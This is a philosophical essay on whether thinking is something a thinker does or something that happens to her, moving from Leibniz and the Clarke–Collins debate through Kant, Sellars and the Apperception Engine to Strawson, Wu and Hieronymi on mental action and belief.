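The inference from "we can't see how a machine could perceive" to "no machine could perceive" may only reflect the limits of our imagination. Leibniz knew this, and he called one of Descartes's arguments for the distinction between mind and body a flimsy sophism because Descartes had inferred that something is false from the fact that we can doubt it. In his 1702 reply to Bayle, he says that our failure to conceive of something does not prove it impossible unless we show where it conflicts with reason. In the *New Essays* he says that we must not deny what we do not understand, but may deny, within the order of nature, what is absolutely unintelligible.

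This distinction is only useful if we can tell the two apart. If Duncan is right about the argument, Leibniz has no general test for this, as Duncan admits. Leibniz can say that roundness is an intelligible modification of an extended thing, but that example does not help us recognize an unintelligible one. Rozemond's reading gives him a better answer, because it supplies a positive ground for calling a perceiving machine impossible. Such a machine would conflict with reason because its activity would have to come from a nature that contains no activity.

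I think that answer clears Leibniz of the charge, but it leaves him with two premises that a materialist can reject. One is that matter is purely passive, which Leibniz himself believed only of bare matter, an abstraction, and not of real bodies. The other is that whatever a material whole can do must be a limited form of what its matter already has. Samuel Clarke defended a very similar principle at length, and Anthony Collins attacked it with examples.

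### Clarke and Collins on wholes and their parts

The dispute began in 1706, when Clarke published an attack on Henry Dodwell, a biblical scholar who held that the soul would perish at death unless God intervened. Clarke asked his readers to imagine three hundred particles, each a mile from the next, which nobody would call one conscious being. He argued that the particles would be just as distinct if they were pushed together until they touched, and asked how arranging them in any way could make them a single thinker. Collins, a wealthy freethinker who had befriended Locke in Locke's last years, replied on Dodwell's behalf.

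Collins answered that order does this sort of thing all the time. A rose can produce its sweet smell in us, though none of its particles can do so alone. Clarke replied with a classification of properties, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Anthony Collins* (2003) sets out in detail. The real properties of a material whole are sums of the same properties in its parts, as the height of a wall is the sum of the heights of its bricks and mortar. If a whole seems to have a property that its parts lack, Clarke puts that property in one of two other classes:

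- **Effects in something else.** Heat, taste and sound belong to the mind of whoever perceives them and not to the object, and Clarke said the same of the smell of the rose.
- **Mere names.** Magnetism, electrical attraction and gravity are only words for what certain motions bring about.

Consciousness fits neither class, because it is obviously real and belongs to the thinker rather than to an onlooker. If it belonged to a brain, it would have to be a sum of little consciousnesses in the brain's particles. Clarke thought this absurd, and he also thought consciousness too unified to be a sum of anything, so he concluded that it belongs to a soul without parts.

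Collins accused Clarke of arguing from ignorance, the same charge that Leibniz faced. In a 1707 passage reprinted in Barham and Keck's *Does Matter Think?*, he says that Clarke has listed the known powers of matter and inferred that there are no others. Collins argues that Clarke needed to prove that no system of matter *could* have a new kind of power. Different powers in different particles, he suggests, might combine into a power unlike any of them, as the parts of a clock together do what no single part does.

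Collins's best example was the eye. However you divide a lump of matter, the pieces will still have size and may still move. But altering the smallest part of an eye may entirely destroy its power to contribute to sight, so that power cannot be in the parts in the way that size is. Clarke answered that the eye's power to see was merely a name, though according to the Stanford Encyclopedia he wavered about this. *Clarke, Collins and Compounds* (Attfield 1977) shows a problem with this answer by applying it to horses. A horse can run, but its muscles and nerves do not each have a smaller power to run. If Clarke declares all such powers unreal, he has to say that horses are unreal too, since being able to live and move is part of being a horse.

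Clarke still had a strong reply, which rested on the words "of the same kind". Collins tried to show that they were ambiguous. A round body does not consist of round parts, so in a narrow sense its roundness is new. But its parts all have some shape, so in a broad sense the whole has only the kind of property its parts have. Collins thought that consciousness was a species of motion as roundness is a species of shape, so it could result from motions in the brain that were not themselves conscious. Clarke answered that the arcs of a circle already curve in the same way as the circle, so its roundness is not new, whereas motion and consciousness have nothing visibly in common. He also quoted Hobbes, himself a materialist, as saying that motion can produce only motion.

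Collins had granted that, in the broad sense, wholes have only the kinds of property found in their parts, so he had to call thinking a sort of motion. The Stanford Encyclopedia reports Rozemond's view that this concession lost him the argument. It also defends Collins on the ground that he thought, as Locke did, that God could make an exception and give thought to matter. That makes him consistent, but it moves him away from Hobbes, who thought that the arrangement of the parts was enough to produce thought.

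Clarke conceded that the soul is extended. He seems to have held that whatever exists must be somewhere, and that the soul could hardly move the body unless it took up space. Collins pointed out that God could then divide the soul, so by Clarke's own reasoning it could not think. If Clarke answered that the soul is extended but naturally indivisible, Collins argued, God might have made some matter naturally indivisible too, and given it thought. Clarke replied that the soul, like space, has an extension that nothing can divide. Attfield seems right that this reply did little to help him.

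Attfield also notices that even Clarke's favourite examples depend on arrangement. A pneumatic drill with its bit retracted is shorter than the drill and the bit laid end to end. To work out the drill's length, we need to know how its parts fit together as well as how long they are. Clarke's principle is more defensible if it says that the properties of a whole follow from properties *of the same kind* in its parts, together with the way the parts are arranged.

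### A glider in the Game of Life

The Game of Life, which the mathematician John Conway devised in 1970, challenges that version of the principle. It has no players and runs on an endless grid of square cells, each either on or off. Every cell has eight neighbours, counting the diagonal ones, and all the cells update together at each step according to one rule. A cell that is on stays on if two or three of its neighbours are on, and a cell that is off turns on if exactly three are. Every other cell is off at the next step.

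Here is what happens to a small pattern called a glider. Hashes mark cells that are on, and dots mark cells that are off.

```
Start      Step 1     Step 2     Step 3     Step 4
. # . .    . . . .    . . . .    . . . .    . . . .
. . # .    # . # .    . . # .    . # . .    . . # .
# # # .    . # # .    # . # .    . . # #    . . . #
. . . .    . # . .    . # # .    . # # .    . # # #
```

At the first step, the top cell turns off because only one of its neighbours is on. The cell below the middle of the bottom row turns on because three of its neighbours are on. After four steps, the original shape reappears one cell down and one cell to the right. On an otherwise empty grid, it will keep moving this way forever.

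The glider moves although none of its cells moves, and no cell has been on the whole time. This is a harder case for Clarke than the circle, because the arcs of a circle at least curve, while the cells have no motion that could add up to the glider's. The glider also resembles Collins's eye, because removing one of its five cells can stop its movement altogether instead of reducing it by a fifth. If you switch off the top cell at the start, the pattern turns into a ring of six cells in three steps and never changes again.

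Clarke could say that "the glider moves" is a mere name for cells switching on and off. He would have a point, since anyone with the rule and the starting grid can work out every later grid without mentioning gliders. But a wave on a pond similarly travels across while the water mostly goes up and down, and it would be odd to call something that can overturn a boat only a name. William Wimsatt, whom the Stanford Encyclopedia presents as an unwitting successor to Collins, counts properties that depend on organisation as emergent even if we can fully explain them. In that modest sense the glider's movement is emergent, and wholes do have properties that are not just more of what their parts have.

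It doesn't follow that the glider is active. Each cell's state depends on the cells around it one step earlier, and the glider changes only when its cells do. If every part of a thing only passes on changes, and the whole changes only when its parts do, then the whole cannot be the ultimate source of any change. So if being active means beginning a change in this strict sense, passive things seem unable to make up an active one. This is not a strong objection to materialism, though, because human thinkers don't seem to begin changes in this sense either.

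If being active means regulating one's own changes, passive parts can make an active whole. A thermostat and a boiler each only respond to what happens to them, but together they keep a room at a steady temperature, which neither could do alone. The glider is not active in this sense, because it cannot repair itself after losing a cell.

A defender of Leibniz can accept all this and still deny that thinking is anything like gliding or keeping a room warm. He can say that the five cells are one glider only because we choose to group them, whereas a perceiver is really one thing. Collins would answer that organisation can make many parts into one thing, as it does in an oak that stays the same tree while its matter changes. The defender can also say that a glider never acts on itself, because its cells only affect their neighbours, but this assumes that thinkers do more than that.

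Leibniz's best reply is that the glider's movement, though surprising, can be explained by cells in different places switching on and off. Someone who walked around the grid might miss the movement if she watched only one cell and its neighbours, and this is a fair criticism of using the mill to find out what a machine is doing. But once she knew the rule and looked at a larger area, she could work out that the pattern has to move. To answer Leibniz fully, a materialist would need an account of perceiving that let a visitor to the mill work out, in the same way, that the machine perceives.

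## Sensation as received and judgement as made

Leibniz counted every perception as active, even the unconscious ones. Other opponents of materialism accepted that sensing is largely something that happens to us, but argued that activity begins when we judge what we have sensed. If they were right, a purely passive thing might have sensations but could never think that one thing is bigger than another.

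### Cudworth's mirror, eye and mind

Cudworth made this case in a treatise on morality published in 1731, more than forty years after his death. He imagines putting a watch in front of a mirror, then a living eye, then an eye with a mind behind it. Light from the watch presses on the mirror and the eye in the same way, but the mirror perceives nothing, while the eye is aware of colours, shapes and movements, one after another. Only the mind understands that the spring causes the motion, that the balance moderates it, and that the hand moving round the dial measures time.

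Cudworth infers that ideas such as cause, equality, and whole and part come from the mind. They have no colour or shape, so the eye does not receive them. But anything that reaches the mind from outside objects must come through the senses, so the mind must produce these ideas itself, by comparing one thing with another. He thinks people miss this because the sight of a watch usually prompts these ideas, and people mistake what prompts an idea for what produces it.

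He did not think the mind invents the relations. The spring of a watch really does drive the wheels, and a heap of the same gold and brass would not tell the time. He imagines an enemy agent who persuades a huge army that order is only a notion its commanders made up to keep the soldiers obedient. The soldiers abandon their ranks, and a handful of well-ordered men defeat them.

The argument assumes that the senses deliver separate items without relations between them, which is false of the eye. Many cells in the retina respond to the difference in brightness between a small spot and its surroundings, so the eye registers a simple relation before anyone judges anything. This is a problem for Cudworth's claim about equality and inequality, but less so for his claim about means and ends, since no cell in the eye responds to the fact that the balance is there to keep time.

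### Rousseau's two sticks

In *Profession of Faith of a Savoyard Vicar*, part of his book *Émile* (1762), Rousseau has a country priest give a simpler version. The priest says you can see a long stick and a short stick at the same time without comparing them, just as you can look at your hand without counting your fingers. Seeing both sticks is therefore different from judging that one is shorter.

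The priest then argues from error. Suppose he says that the short stick is a third as long as the other, when it is a quarter. His sensations can't be at fault, because he certainly feels what he feels. If the judgement were just another sensation, it could never be wrong either. Since it is wrong, he concludes that judging is something he does, and that he made the error in judging. He adds that if our senses were merely passive, we could never know that the body we touch is the one we see.

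Rousseau later described this as a reply to Claude-Adrien Helvétius, who notoriously claimed in *De l'esprit* (1758) that to judge is to feel. Audidière (2016), in *Why do Helvétius' writings matter?*, shows that Rousseau wrote the first version before he had read Helvétius. His target was the article "Evidence" in the French *Encyclopédie*. His earliest notes in the margins of *De l'esprit* distinguish judging from feeling but don't mention activity.

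Audidière also argues that Helvétius never called judgement passive. Helvétius described it in three steps. We attend to two objects because we seek pleasure and avoid pain. We compare them by observing each in turn. Then we name the resulting impression, using words that habit has attached to such impressions. In his account, to judge is therefore to say what one feels, which requires no faculty beyond sensitivity and memory.

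This gives Helvétius an answer to the argument from error. The priest may have glanced too briefly at the short stick, or used the wrong word out of habit. Helvétius held that false judgements come from accidental causes like these. Rousseau wrote beside the passage that he agreed, although he thought Helvétius had not proved it. But if accidents can explain a bad comparison, the error alone doesn't show that a special active power made the comparison.

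The priest says that the less his judgements depend on him, the closer he is to the truth. This is sensible when he is judging sticks, but it fits awkwardly with his argument because it makes his activity look more like a source of mistakes than of knowledge.

### An electronic comparator

A comparator is a useful test of Rousseau's argument because it does almost nothing except compare. It is a circuit with two inputs and one output, which switches to a level an engineer might label "greater" when the voltage at the first input is higher than at the second. Three volts at the first input produces "greater" against two volts but not against four, so the output depends on how the inputs are related. Rousseau thought that merely sensitive beings could not respond to a relation like this.

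The circuit can also get the comparison wrong when both inputs are right. Real comparators have a slight imbalance called an offset. With an offset of five millivolts, a comparator might signal "greater" even though the first voltage is two millivolts lower than the second. The error is in the comparison, as it was with the sticks, but the circuit only passes on changes it receives. So something can make errors of comparison without being active in the sense of beginning a change.

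It would still be odd to say that the comparator judges. Its output is wrong only because an engineer wanted it to switch when the two voltages were equal. Another engineer might want it to switch five millivolts earlier, and for her the same circuit would be working correctly. The priest's answer about the sticks is wrong regardless of what anyone wants from him. He can also lay the short stick along the long one, find that it fits four times, and change his answer because he sees that it was false.

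Some comparators also measure their own offset and subtract it, so the ability to correct oneself isn't enough to separate the priest from the circuit. Gibbons's condition, that a thinker must be moved by seeing something as a reason, separates them better. The comparator uses the measurement, but it has no view about voltages that the measurement could give it a reason to abandon. Reasons therefore don't govern what it does, and in that sense it is not active. But the comparator is a simple circuit, and its failure to meet the condition doesn't show that a more complicated one would have to fail too.

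Rousseau wanted a stronger kind of activity than this. His priest says that a watch does not move spontaneously, because its spring will not rewind itself once it has run down. He says he knows that he moves spontaneously because he wills to move his arm and feels it move with no other immediate cause. But a person also runs down without food, and she can't tell from the feeling of willing what caused her to will.

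### Kant on combination

Immanuel Kant built his theory of knowledge on a similar division. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Kant* describes receptivity and spontaneity as the two most basic powers of the mind in his account. Receptivity, the capacity to be affected by something, belongs to the senses. Spontaneity, which the *Critique of Pure Reason* describes as the mind's power to produce representations itself, belongs to the understanding.

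Rousseau's priest needed his active power to relate two sticks, but Kant thought that we need ours even to perceive one stick as a single thing. Its colour, hardness and length reach us as separate representations. In a passage he added to the second edition in 1787 (B129–130), Kant says that their combination can never come to us through the senses. One way to see why is that a combination we sensed would be one more impression, and something would still have to hold all the impressions together. Kant concludes that objects cannot give us combination, and that the subject must carry it out as an act of its own.

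Kant adds that this is true whether or not we are conscious of combining anything. That makes it hard to tell whether the act belongs to the person or only to a part of her mind. If someone combines colour and hardness without knowing it, the combining may be no more her own doing than her visual system's binding of colour to shape. Peacocke finds Kant's statements about judgement equivocal on this point. Kant describes judgement as the work of several faculties, which sounds like mere mental activity. But he also says that a special self-awareness, which he calls apperception, necessarily accompanies it, and philosophers now associate a similar awareness with intentional action.

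Kant makes a claim that is more clearly about the thinker in the third section of the *Groundwork of the Metaphysics of Morals* (1785), where he says that reason must regard itself as the author of its principles, independently of outside influences. He argues that nobody can make a judgement while believing that something other than reason is directing it. This is plausible, because if a woman who had just added 67 and 78 learned that a hypnotist had made her say "145", she would have to check the answer before she could treat it as her own judgement.

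But this shows how she must regard her thinking, and she could be wrong about what it is. It also doesn't follow that every cause would undermine the judgement as the hypnotist does. The hypnotist could just as easily have made her say "135". It is much less troubling if her brain causes her to say "145" because it is good at addition.

In the *Critique of Practical Reason* (1788), Kant attacks philosophers who call a person free as long as the causes of her actions are inside her. He says this would be no better than the "freedom of a turnspit", a device for rotating roasting meat, which also moves by itself once someone has wound it up. Whether the inner causes are bits of matter or ideas, he argues, each state follows from an earlier one that is no longer in the person's power.

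This remark is forceful, but it is about moral responsibility. Anyone using it against thinking machines would have to show that doing a sum requires the same freedom as keeping a promise. Kant once argued that because thinking is spontaneous, the thinker is free, but he later gave up that inference and distinguished the freedom involved in thinking from freedom of the will.

### Whether a mechanism could be spontaneous

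Patricia Kitcher argued in 1990 that Kant's spontaneity is compatible with mechanism. On her reading, unconscious processes inside a person do the combining and provide the abilities needed to be an agent, but the person does not perform them. The rules that govern these processes only describe what happens, as the law of gravity describes how the planets move. This reading is functionalist, meaning that it defines mental states by what they do rather than what they are made of. It fits Kant's remark about unconscious combining very well.

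Robert Pippin rejected it in *Kant on the Spontaneity of Mind* (1987) and later work. Maraguat, in *Apercepción y sistemas causales* (2007), says Pippin thinks that Kant's account of thinking rules out thinking automata from the start. Merritt, in *Reflection, Enlightenment, and the Significance of Spontaneity in Kant*, explains that Pippin objects that Kitcher leaves out the normative side of thought, the fact that we can think well or badly. A planet can't break the law of gravity, so it can't make a mistake about it. Someone who judges that two sticks are equal takes a position that may be incorrect, and she is answerable for it. A series of states in her head, however regular, does not seem to amount to taking a position.

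Pippin is right that a description of what regularly happens in someone's head leaves out whether she got the answer right. But a standard of correctness also applies to a pocket calculator, which can give a wrong answer while obeying the laws of physics. Pippin therefore also needs to claim that a thinker must hold *herself* to the standard and that no mechanism could do this. The second claim is the one in dispute, and Maraguat defends the view that a Kantian thinker might be an automaton.

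Kant's lectures on metaphysics give Pippin some support. In them, Kant says that matter has only receptivity and that we must not explain any event in the world by spontaneity. If the understanding is spontaneous, it cannot be one of nature's mechanisms. This argument is faithful to Kant, but it relies on the old premise that matter is passive, so it won't persuade anyone who agrees with Priestley.

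One can also side with Pippin against mechanism and with Kitcher against agency. Kant thought we can only make sense of living things by treating them as directed towards ends. A growing tree is directed in this way, but nobody holds it responsible for how it grows. If the understanding works like that, it is spontaneous and not a mechanism, but its combining is not the act of a responsible agent.

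### Sellars's relative spontaneity

Wilfrid Sellars described a middle case in a 1970 lecture. *Thought, Freedom, and Embodiment in Kant and Sellars* (O'Shea, 2017) explains it with Sellars's own comparison to a computer. Incoming data sets off a search, but how the search proceeds depends on the computer's own dispositions. Sellars called this "relative spontaneity" and said it was still a form of passivity, "though not sheer passivity". The computer is a cause, but something else caused it to act as one. The same is true of the software agent that finishes a task overnight. Sellars called a mind with only this much spontaneity a thinking mechanism.

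Kitcher held that this is the only kind of spontaneity Kant can coherently claim for the understanding. Sellars did not think it was all there is to a human mind, and O'Shea objects to commentators who say he did. A thinking mechanism searches for one thing rather than another, and Sellars asked what makes that thing relevant. He thought the answer must involve a purpose, and that Kant's first *Critique* leaves purposes out of its account of experience. He looked for the missing purpose in Kant's ethics, in a person's ability to act for the sake of a principle.

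Merritt says that Sellars also doubted whether the first *Critique* could account for activities such as philosophising or inventing plots for novels. Programs now produce plots on request, so a plot is weak evidence that its source is more than a thinking mechanism. Sellars's question about purpose still matters, because a program can produce a plot without any reason of its own for doing so.

To show what a more independent thinker might have, Merritt discusses Kant's example of a student who has mastered Christian Wolff's philosophical system and can work out what follows from its principles. But if someone disputes one of his definitions, he does not know where to find another. Kant calls him "a plaster cast of a living human being". Merritt thinks the student is still thinking in a sense, since he can tell which claims support which. But he cannot criticise what he has learned, or reject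 it for good reasons. She suggests that this independence comes in degrees, from slavish imitators to great discoverers. If so, a mechanism might have some of it, and it would be hard to say how much is enough for real spontaneity.

According to Merritt, Henry Allison thinks that Kant never meant to say what kind of thing a mind is. We have to conceive of thinking as spontaneous to treat it as answerable to norms, on Allison's reading, but this is not a claim that the mind stands outside the causal order. This reading makes Kant's position much easier to accept. It also means that spontaneity cannot prove that a thinker is not a mechanism.

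Kant also argued that being aware of oneself as one continuing thinker does not prove that a single thing did all the thinking. He imagined a series of substances that pass on their whole state of consciousness, as one elastic ball passes its motion to another. The last substance would remember all the earlier thoughts as its own, although it had been there for only some of them. O'Shea explains that Sellars used this point to suggest that the thinker might be a material body whose particles come and go. Kant rejected materialism about the mind, so this is Sellars's revision of Kant rather than an interpretation.

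### A program that combines its inputs

*Making sense of sensory input* (2019) describes the Apperception Engine, a program that Richard Evans and colleagues built on Kant's model. It receives a short sequence of sensor readings and constructs a theory that explains them. If a sensor reads on, off, on, off, the program might posit an object with two states and a rule that each state is followed by the other. It can use this theory to predict the next reading, and a person can inspect the theory to see how the program reached its prediction.

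Many theories will fit a short sequence, including one that merely lists the readings. The program therefore also requires its theories to meet "unity conditions", which are its version of Kantian combination. For example, some chain of relations must connect all the objects in a theory, and rules must connect each moment to the next. *Evaluating the Apperception Engine* (Evans, 2020) reports that the program did much better than neural networks on a variety of prediction tasks, and that removing any one of the unity conditions made its performance noticeably worse.

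The inputs were tiny, under 300 bits each, so the tests don't show that the method would work on anything like human experience. They do show that a mechanism can combine inputs under broadly Kantian rules, and that the rules help it predict. Kitcher's reading requires this to be possible. Pippin, however, could grant all of it and point out that the program's designers chose the unity conditions, and that the program has no way to assess whether those conditions are good.

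The program's name could also mislead, because *Making sense of sensory input* uses "apperception" to mean assimilating sensory information into a coherent whole. For Kant, it also involves a thinker's awareness that her thoughts are hers. The tests measured how well the program predicted its inputs, and better predictions would not show that it was aware of making them.

### Geach on what we think with

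In an essay called "What Do We Think With?" (1969), Peter Geach used the activity of thinking to argue that we don't think with the brain or with any other organ. Dillard (2024), in *Out of the Ordinary*, identifies two crucial premises, that thinking is basic and that it is "non-clockable". The argument can be set out like this:

1. Thinking is a basic activity. A person does not think by doing something else, in the way that she votes by raising her hand.
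2. Thinking is not clockable. We cannot time a thought as we time a process.
3. The activity of a bodily organ is clockable.
4. If an organ did our thinking, then thinking would either be a clockable process or be something we do by means of one.
5. So thinking is not the activity of any bodily organ.

An example makes the second premise seem less strange. If a speaker takes two seconds to say "the short stick is a quarter as long as the other", she may have said half the words after one second, but she has not made half the judgement. She judges nothing about the sticks' relative length until she connects the two in thought.

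Geach needs both premises. Winning a race has no duration either, since a runner wins at the instant she crosses the line, yet she wins with her legs. Geach could reply that winning is not basic, because the runner wins by running, and running takes time.

But calling an action "basic" only rules out other actions that the person performs as a means to it, not the bodily processes that make it up. Raising an arm is a standard example of a basic action because most people don't raise an arm by first doing something else, yet nerves still fire and muscles still contract, which takes time. If "by means of" refers to another action of the thinker, step 4 is false, since her brain processes are not actions that she performs. If it refers to any underlying process, step 4 may be true, but the first premise no longer excludes such a process.

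*Starting* to raise an arm is a basic act with no duration, and we plainly do it with our bodies. Geach might answer that the start has an exact time and a thought does not. But falling asleep has no exact time either, and nobody concludes from this that we fall asleep without using our brains.

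## How much of thinking is done and how much happens

Rousseau, Kant and Geach treated judging as something the thinker does. In *Mental ballistics* (2003), Galen Strawson argues that judging is not an action, and that most reasoning, imagining and deciding isn't either. He accepts that people perform some mental actions, but thinks these only prepare the mind for thoughts, which then arrive by themselves.

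Suppose a juror is deciding whether to believe a witness. The witness says he was standing across the street at eleven at night when the defendant left a shop, and he recognised the defendant's face. The juror goes over this in her head. Her mind drifts to what she will have for dinner, and she brings it back. Then it strikes her that a police officer said the street lamp outside the shop was broken. She concludes that the witness could not have seen the defendant's face.

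### Strawson's argument from control

On Strawson's view, the juror acts when she sets her mind to the question and when she brings it back from thoughts of dinner. She may also act when she pictures the street again or repeats a key phrase to herself. But the thought about the lamp and her conclusion just come to her. He compares this to throwing a dart. The throw is an action, but the dart's entering the board is not a further action, just as a tree's growth is not a further action by the person who planted it.

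His argument is roughly this:

1. An event is an action only if someone intentionally controls it.
2. A thinker can intentionally control whether she attends to a question, but not which thoughts then come to her.
3. So the coming of those thoughts, including judgements and decisions, is not an action.

To illustrate the second line, he announces that he is about to think something, and the thought that comes to him is that swifts live their lives on the wing. He intended to think something, but he didn't intend to think about swifts.

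This line is hard to deny because of a puzzle that Boyle explains. A person who raises her arm has some idea of the movement, and this idea causes the movement. A thought can't be produced in the same way, because if the juror already has in mind the thought she aims to think, she has in effect already thought it. She can repeat "the street lamp was broken" to herself on purpose, but she can't have first thought of it by intending to think it.

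George Seli (2017), in *Strawson's Case for Mental Passivity*, considers several meanings of "intentional control" and thinks that none helps Strawson. If it required knowing in advance exactly what one will think, no reasoning would qualify, however active, because someone who already knew she would think "24" would have no need to work out 288 divided by 12. It might instead mean bringing a thought about directly, and not by doing something else first. Seli replies that raising an arm also depends on nerves and muscles that run by themselves once started, so hardly anything would be an action by this standard.

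Another possibility is that the intention is not enough to cause the particular thought that comes. Seli answers that it is enough, because it starts a process that produces the thought, just as switching on a washing machine is enough to make the clothes tumble in one exact way. This reply seems to help Strawson, because nobody who switches on a washing machine controls how each sock moves, even if pressing the button made it move that way. An answer to Strawson has to show that the juror's thoughts are more closely connected to her intention than the socks' movements are to the button.

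### Intending a thought under a general description

An example of Peacocke's suggests what the connection might be, though she uses it to argue that what a thought is about can depend on the intention behind it. Someone sets out to think of a possible name for her dog, and thinks "Freddie". The thinker didn't have "Freddie" in mind beforehand, only the description "a possible name for my dog", and her thought is an intentional action under that description.

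The juror can similarly set out to think of a reason to doubt the witness. When she thinks of the lamp, she has done what she meant to do, although she didn't know in advance what the reason would be. She can also reject thoughts that don't fit. If it occurs to her that the witness seemed nervous, she may decide that most people are nervous in court and keep looking. Peacocke describes this sort of guidance in a word game, where a player who needs an adjective but comes up with nouns can call more words to mind until she gets "squishy".

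But any first name will do for the dog, and Peacocke's thinker believes this before she starts, so she succeeds just by thinking of a name. A juror assessing a witness can't decide in advance that whatever comes to mind will be a reason for doubt, because what comes to mind might be that the witness wore a green tie. She has to see that the lamp matters and the tie doesn't, and she can't make the lamp matter by intending it to. So the dog example shows how the juror can intentionally search for a reason, but not that she intentionally judges that she has found one.

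Strawson could say that even the search is like throwing a dart, but this comparison helps him less than it seems to. When a good player aims at the bullseye and hits it, hitting it is something she did, although the dart had left her hand. A beginner who hits it once by luck deserves less credit, because his throws don't reliably land where he aims. People who are good at assessing testimony are like the good player, since they reliably think of relevant objections.

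### Wu on attention and automatic processes

Wayne Wu, in *Mental Action and the Threat of Automaticity*, argues that Strawson's reasoning would also eliminate the few mental actions Strawson accepts. Setting one's mind to a problem may involve picturing a scene or rehearsing an inference, and Strawson denies that picturing and inferring are things we do. The same reasoning also counts against bodily actions. When someone reaches for a glass, she doesn't choose the exact path of her hand, the force of her grip or the order in which her muscles contract. If a process that runs automatically is never an action, then her reaching for the glass isn't an action either.

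Wu's solution is that a person controls an event *as* the kind of thing she intends, and that the same event can be automatic in other respects. A pianist who has mastered a piece intends to play it and does, but she no longer intends each movement of her left hand, so those movements are automatic. She practised to make them automatic, so it would be odd to conclude that she is no longer the one playing.

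According to Wu, the intention directs attention. At any moment, a person could bring many memories to mind and do many things with each of them, which Wu calls the Many-Many Problem. The juror remembers the lamp, the green tie and the name of the judge. Once she has thought of the lamp, she could use the memory to assess the witness or wonder what the council spends on repairs. She solves the problem when her intention to assess the witness brings one memory to mind and causes her to put it to one use. The selection is part of her action, as the movements of her fingers are part of tying her shoelaces. She does not inspect her memories and pick one. Wu takes this selection to be what William James meant by attention, and he concludes that all conscious mental action is a form of attention.

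So the juror controls her thinking insofar as she is assessing the witness, but it is automatic that her thought is about a lamp. The thought about dinner doesn't match any intention she had, so she is passive with respect to it. This account explains the difference between the two thoughts better than Strawson's does. Both arrived unannounced, but the thought about the lamp arrived because she was trying to assess the witness.

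Wu concedes more to Strawson about judgement. He assumes, for the sake of argument, that nobody can intend to judge that a particular thing is true. If so, the juror doesn't control her judgement that the witness couldn't have seen the face. It is the automatic end of a process that she did control. Wu thinks this is as it should be, because once she sees that the evidence settles the matter, she has nothing more to do. Joost Ziff similarly calls conscious reasoning a voluntary activity with an involuntary conclusion.

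### Whether believing for reasons is a kind of activity

Pamela Hieronymi agrees that nobody can believe at will, but she doesn't think this makes belief passive. In *Controlling Attitudes* (2004), she distinguishes between reasons that bear on whether something is true and reasons that bear on whether it would be good to believe it. For the juror, the broken lamp is a reason of the first kind. Suppose the juror also realises that if she believed the witness, the jury would agree and she could go home for the weekend. This may completely convince her that believing him would be convenient, but it still doesn't make her believe him.

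To act on the second kind of reason, she would need managerial control. She might, for example, spend the lunch break with jurors who trust the witness, hoping to come to share their confidence. She exercises evaluative control when she considers the lamp, and this needs no extra step, because being convinced that the witness couldn't have seen the face is already believing it.

It is surprisingly hard to say why believing at will is impossible. The philosopher Bernard Williams argued that beliefs aim at truth, so a person could not regard something as her belief if she knew she had acquired it regardless of whether it was true. Jonathan Bennett replied with an imaginary community, the Credamites, who can will themselves to believe things and then forget having done so. Hieronymi thinks this defeats Williams's argument as he gave it. Her own explanation begins with the fact that a believer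 is answerable for the truth of what she believes, so "I wanted to go home" would be the wrong sort of answer if someone asked the juror why she doubts the witness.

In *Research Overview*, Hieronymi (2010) places belief between intentional actions, such as planting azaleas, and sensations, such as headaches. When we ask someone why she has a headache, we want to know what caused it, but when we ask a juror why she doubts a witness, we want her to make a case. She can't treat her doubt as a mere symptom, because it expresses her view of what happened.

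Strawson could accept all of this and still deny that she acts, since he already gives reasons a role when he calls the movement from reasons to a decision "distinctively rational reflex". But Hieronymi also argues that we can't intend at will any more than we can believe at will. A juror who is offered money just for *intending* to return the library book she has lost may want the money, but wanting it doesn't settle whether to return the book. If this sort of involuntariness makes judgement passive, it makes intention passive too, and ordinary bodily actions then result from states that merely happen to us. It seems more reasonable to conclude that voluntary control is only one form of control.

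Boyle thinks philosophers have taken intentional bodily movement as their model of activity, where a person has an aim and then produces something that fits it. They try to fit thinking into this model, and deny that it is active if it won't fit. He points to Thomas Crowther's account of listening to a songbird. The listener keeps herself in a position to hear whatever the bird sings, rather than trying to produce a moment of hearing after which she can stop. If this is a way of being active, not all activity consists in producing something.

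Boyle (2011), in *Active Belief*, applies the point to belief and rejects the idea that we control our beliefs through acts of forming new ones or altering the ones we have. In *‘Making up Your Mind’ and the Activity of Reason*, he also opposes what he calls the Process Theory, on which people exercise this control only when they consciously deliberate and reach a judgement. He suggests that a rational person's beliefs are themselves "acts of reason". On this view, the juror is still active a week after reaching her conclusion, when she hasn't thought about the lamp for days but still holds that the witness was wrong.

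That sounds odd, and Nicholas Koziolek, in *Belief as an Act of Reason*, thinks the oddness comes from an ambiguity. An "act of reason" could be an exercise of someone's rational capacities, or it could be an event in which she does something. He argues that a belief can be the first without being the second. This seems right, and Boyle still has an important point. The juror's belief is active in that it depends on her reasons and she would give it up if the police officer turned out to be mistaken about the lamp, even though she isn't doing anything while she sleeps.

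### How often the mind wanders

These arguments concern thinking that someone has set out to do, but much thinking isn't like that. For *A Wandering Mind Is an Unhappy Mind* (2010), Matthew Killingsworth and Daniel Gilbert used an iPhone app to ask 2,250 adults, at random moments during the day, how they felt, what they were doing, and whether they were thinking about something else. People answered yes to the last question in 46.9 per cent of the samples. The figure was at least 30 per cent for every activity except making love.

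The participants were volunteers who owned iPhones in 2010, so the exact figure may not hold for everyone. A bigger problem here is that the researchers didn't ask whether people were thinking these other thoughts intentionally. If the juror goes home and spends twenty minutes working through the testimony while she washes up, her answer would count as mind-wandering, though she might be thinking harder than she had all day. Conversely, someone who watches a film passively but keeps her mind on it wouldn't count as mind-wandering, even though she is hardly directing her thoughts.

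Peacocke reports that the philosopher Thomas Metzinger, reflecting on empirical research, has argued that two thirds of our conscious mental lives are not active. The rate of mind-wandering that Killingsworth and Gilbert found is too low to account for this figure alone, but Metzinger also counts experience during sleep. If someone is awake for sixteen hours and her mind wanders for 47 per cent of that time, it wanders for about seven and a half hours. Adding eight hours of sleep brings the total to fifteen and a half hours out of twenty-four, or about 65 per cent. This calculation assumes that she is conscious all night and never lets her mind wander on purpose, so two thirds is better read as a rough estimate than as a measurement.

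Even an exact figure would not settle the dispute with Strawson. Metzinger estimates how much of the time people are not in control of their thinking, but Strawson claims that the juror's thoughts are not her doing even when she is concentrating on the witness. If he is right, the passive share is far larger than two thirds, whereas on Wu's view an hour of concentration is an hour of mental action, however many of the thoughts in it arrive automatically.

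### Thought insertion and the feeling of doing

Some people with schizophrenia report what psychiatrists call thought insertion, in which thoughts occur in their own minds but seem to be someone else's. A juror with this symptom might say that the thought "the witness is lying" is in her head, but that another person put it there and is doing the thinking. She isn't describing a voice she hears. So a thought can occur in someone's mind without her feeling that she is thinking it.

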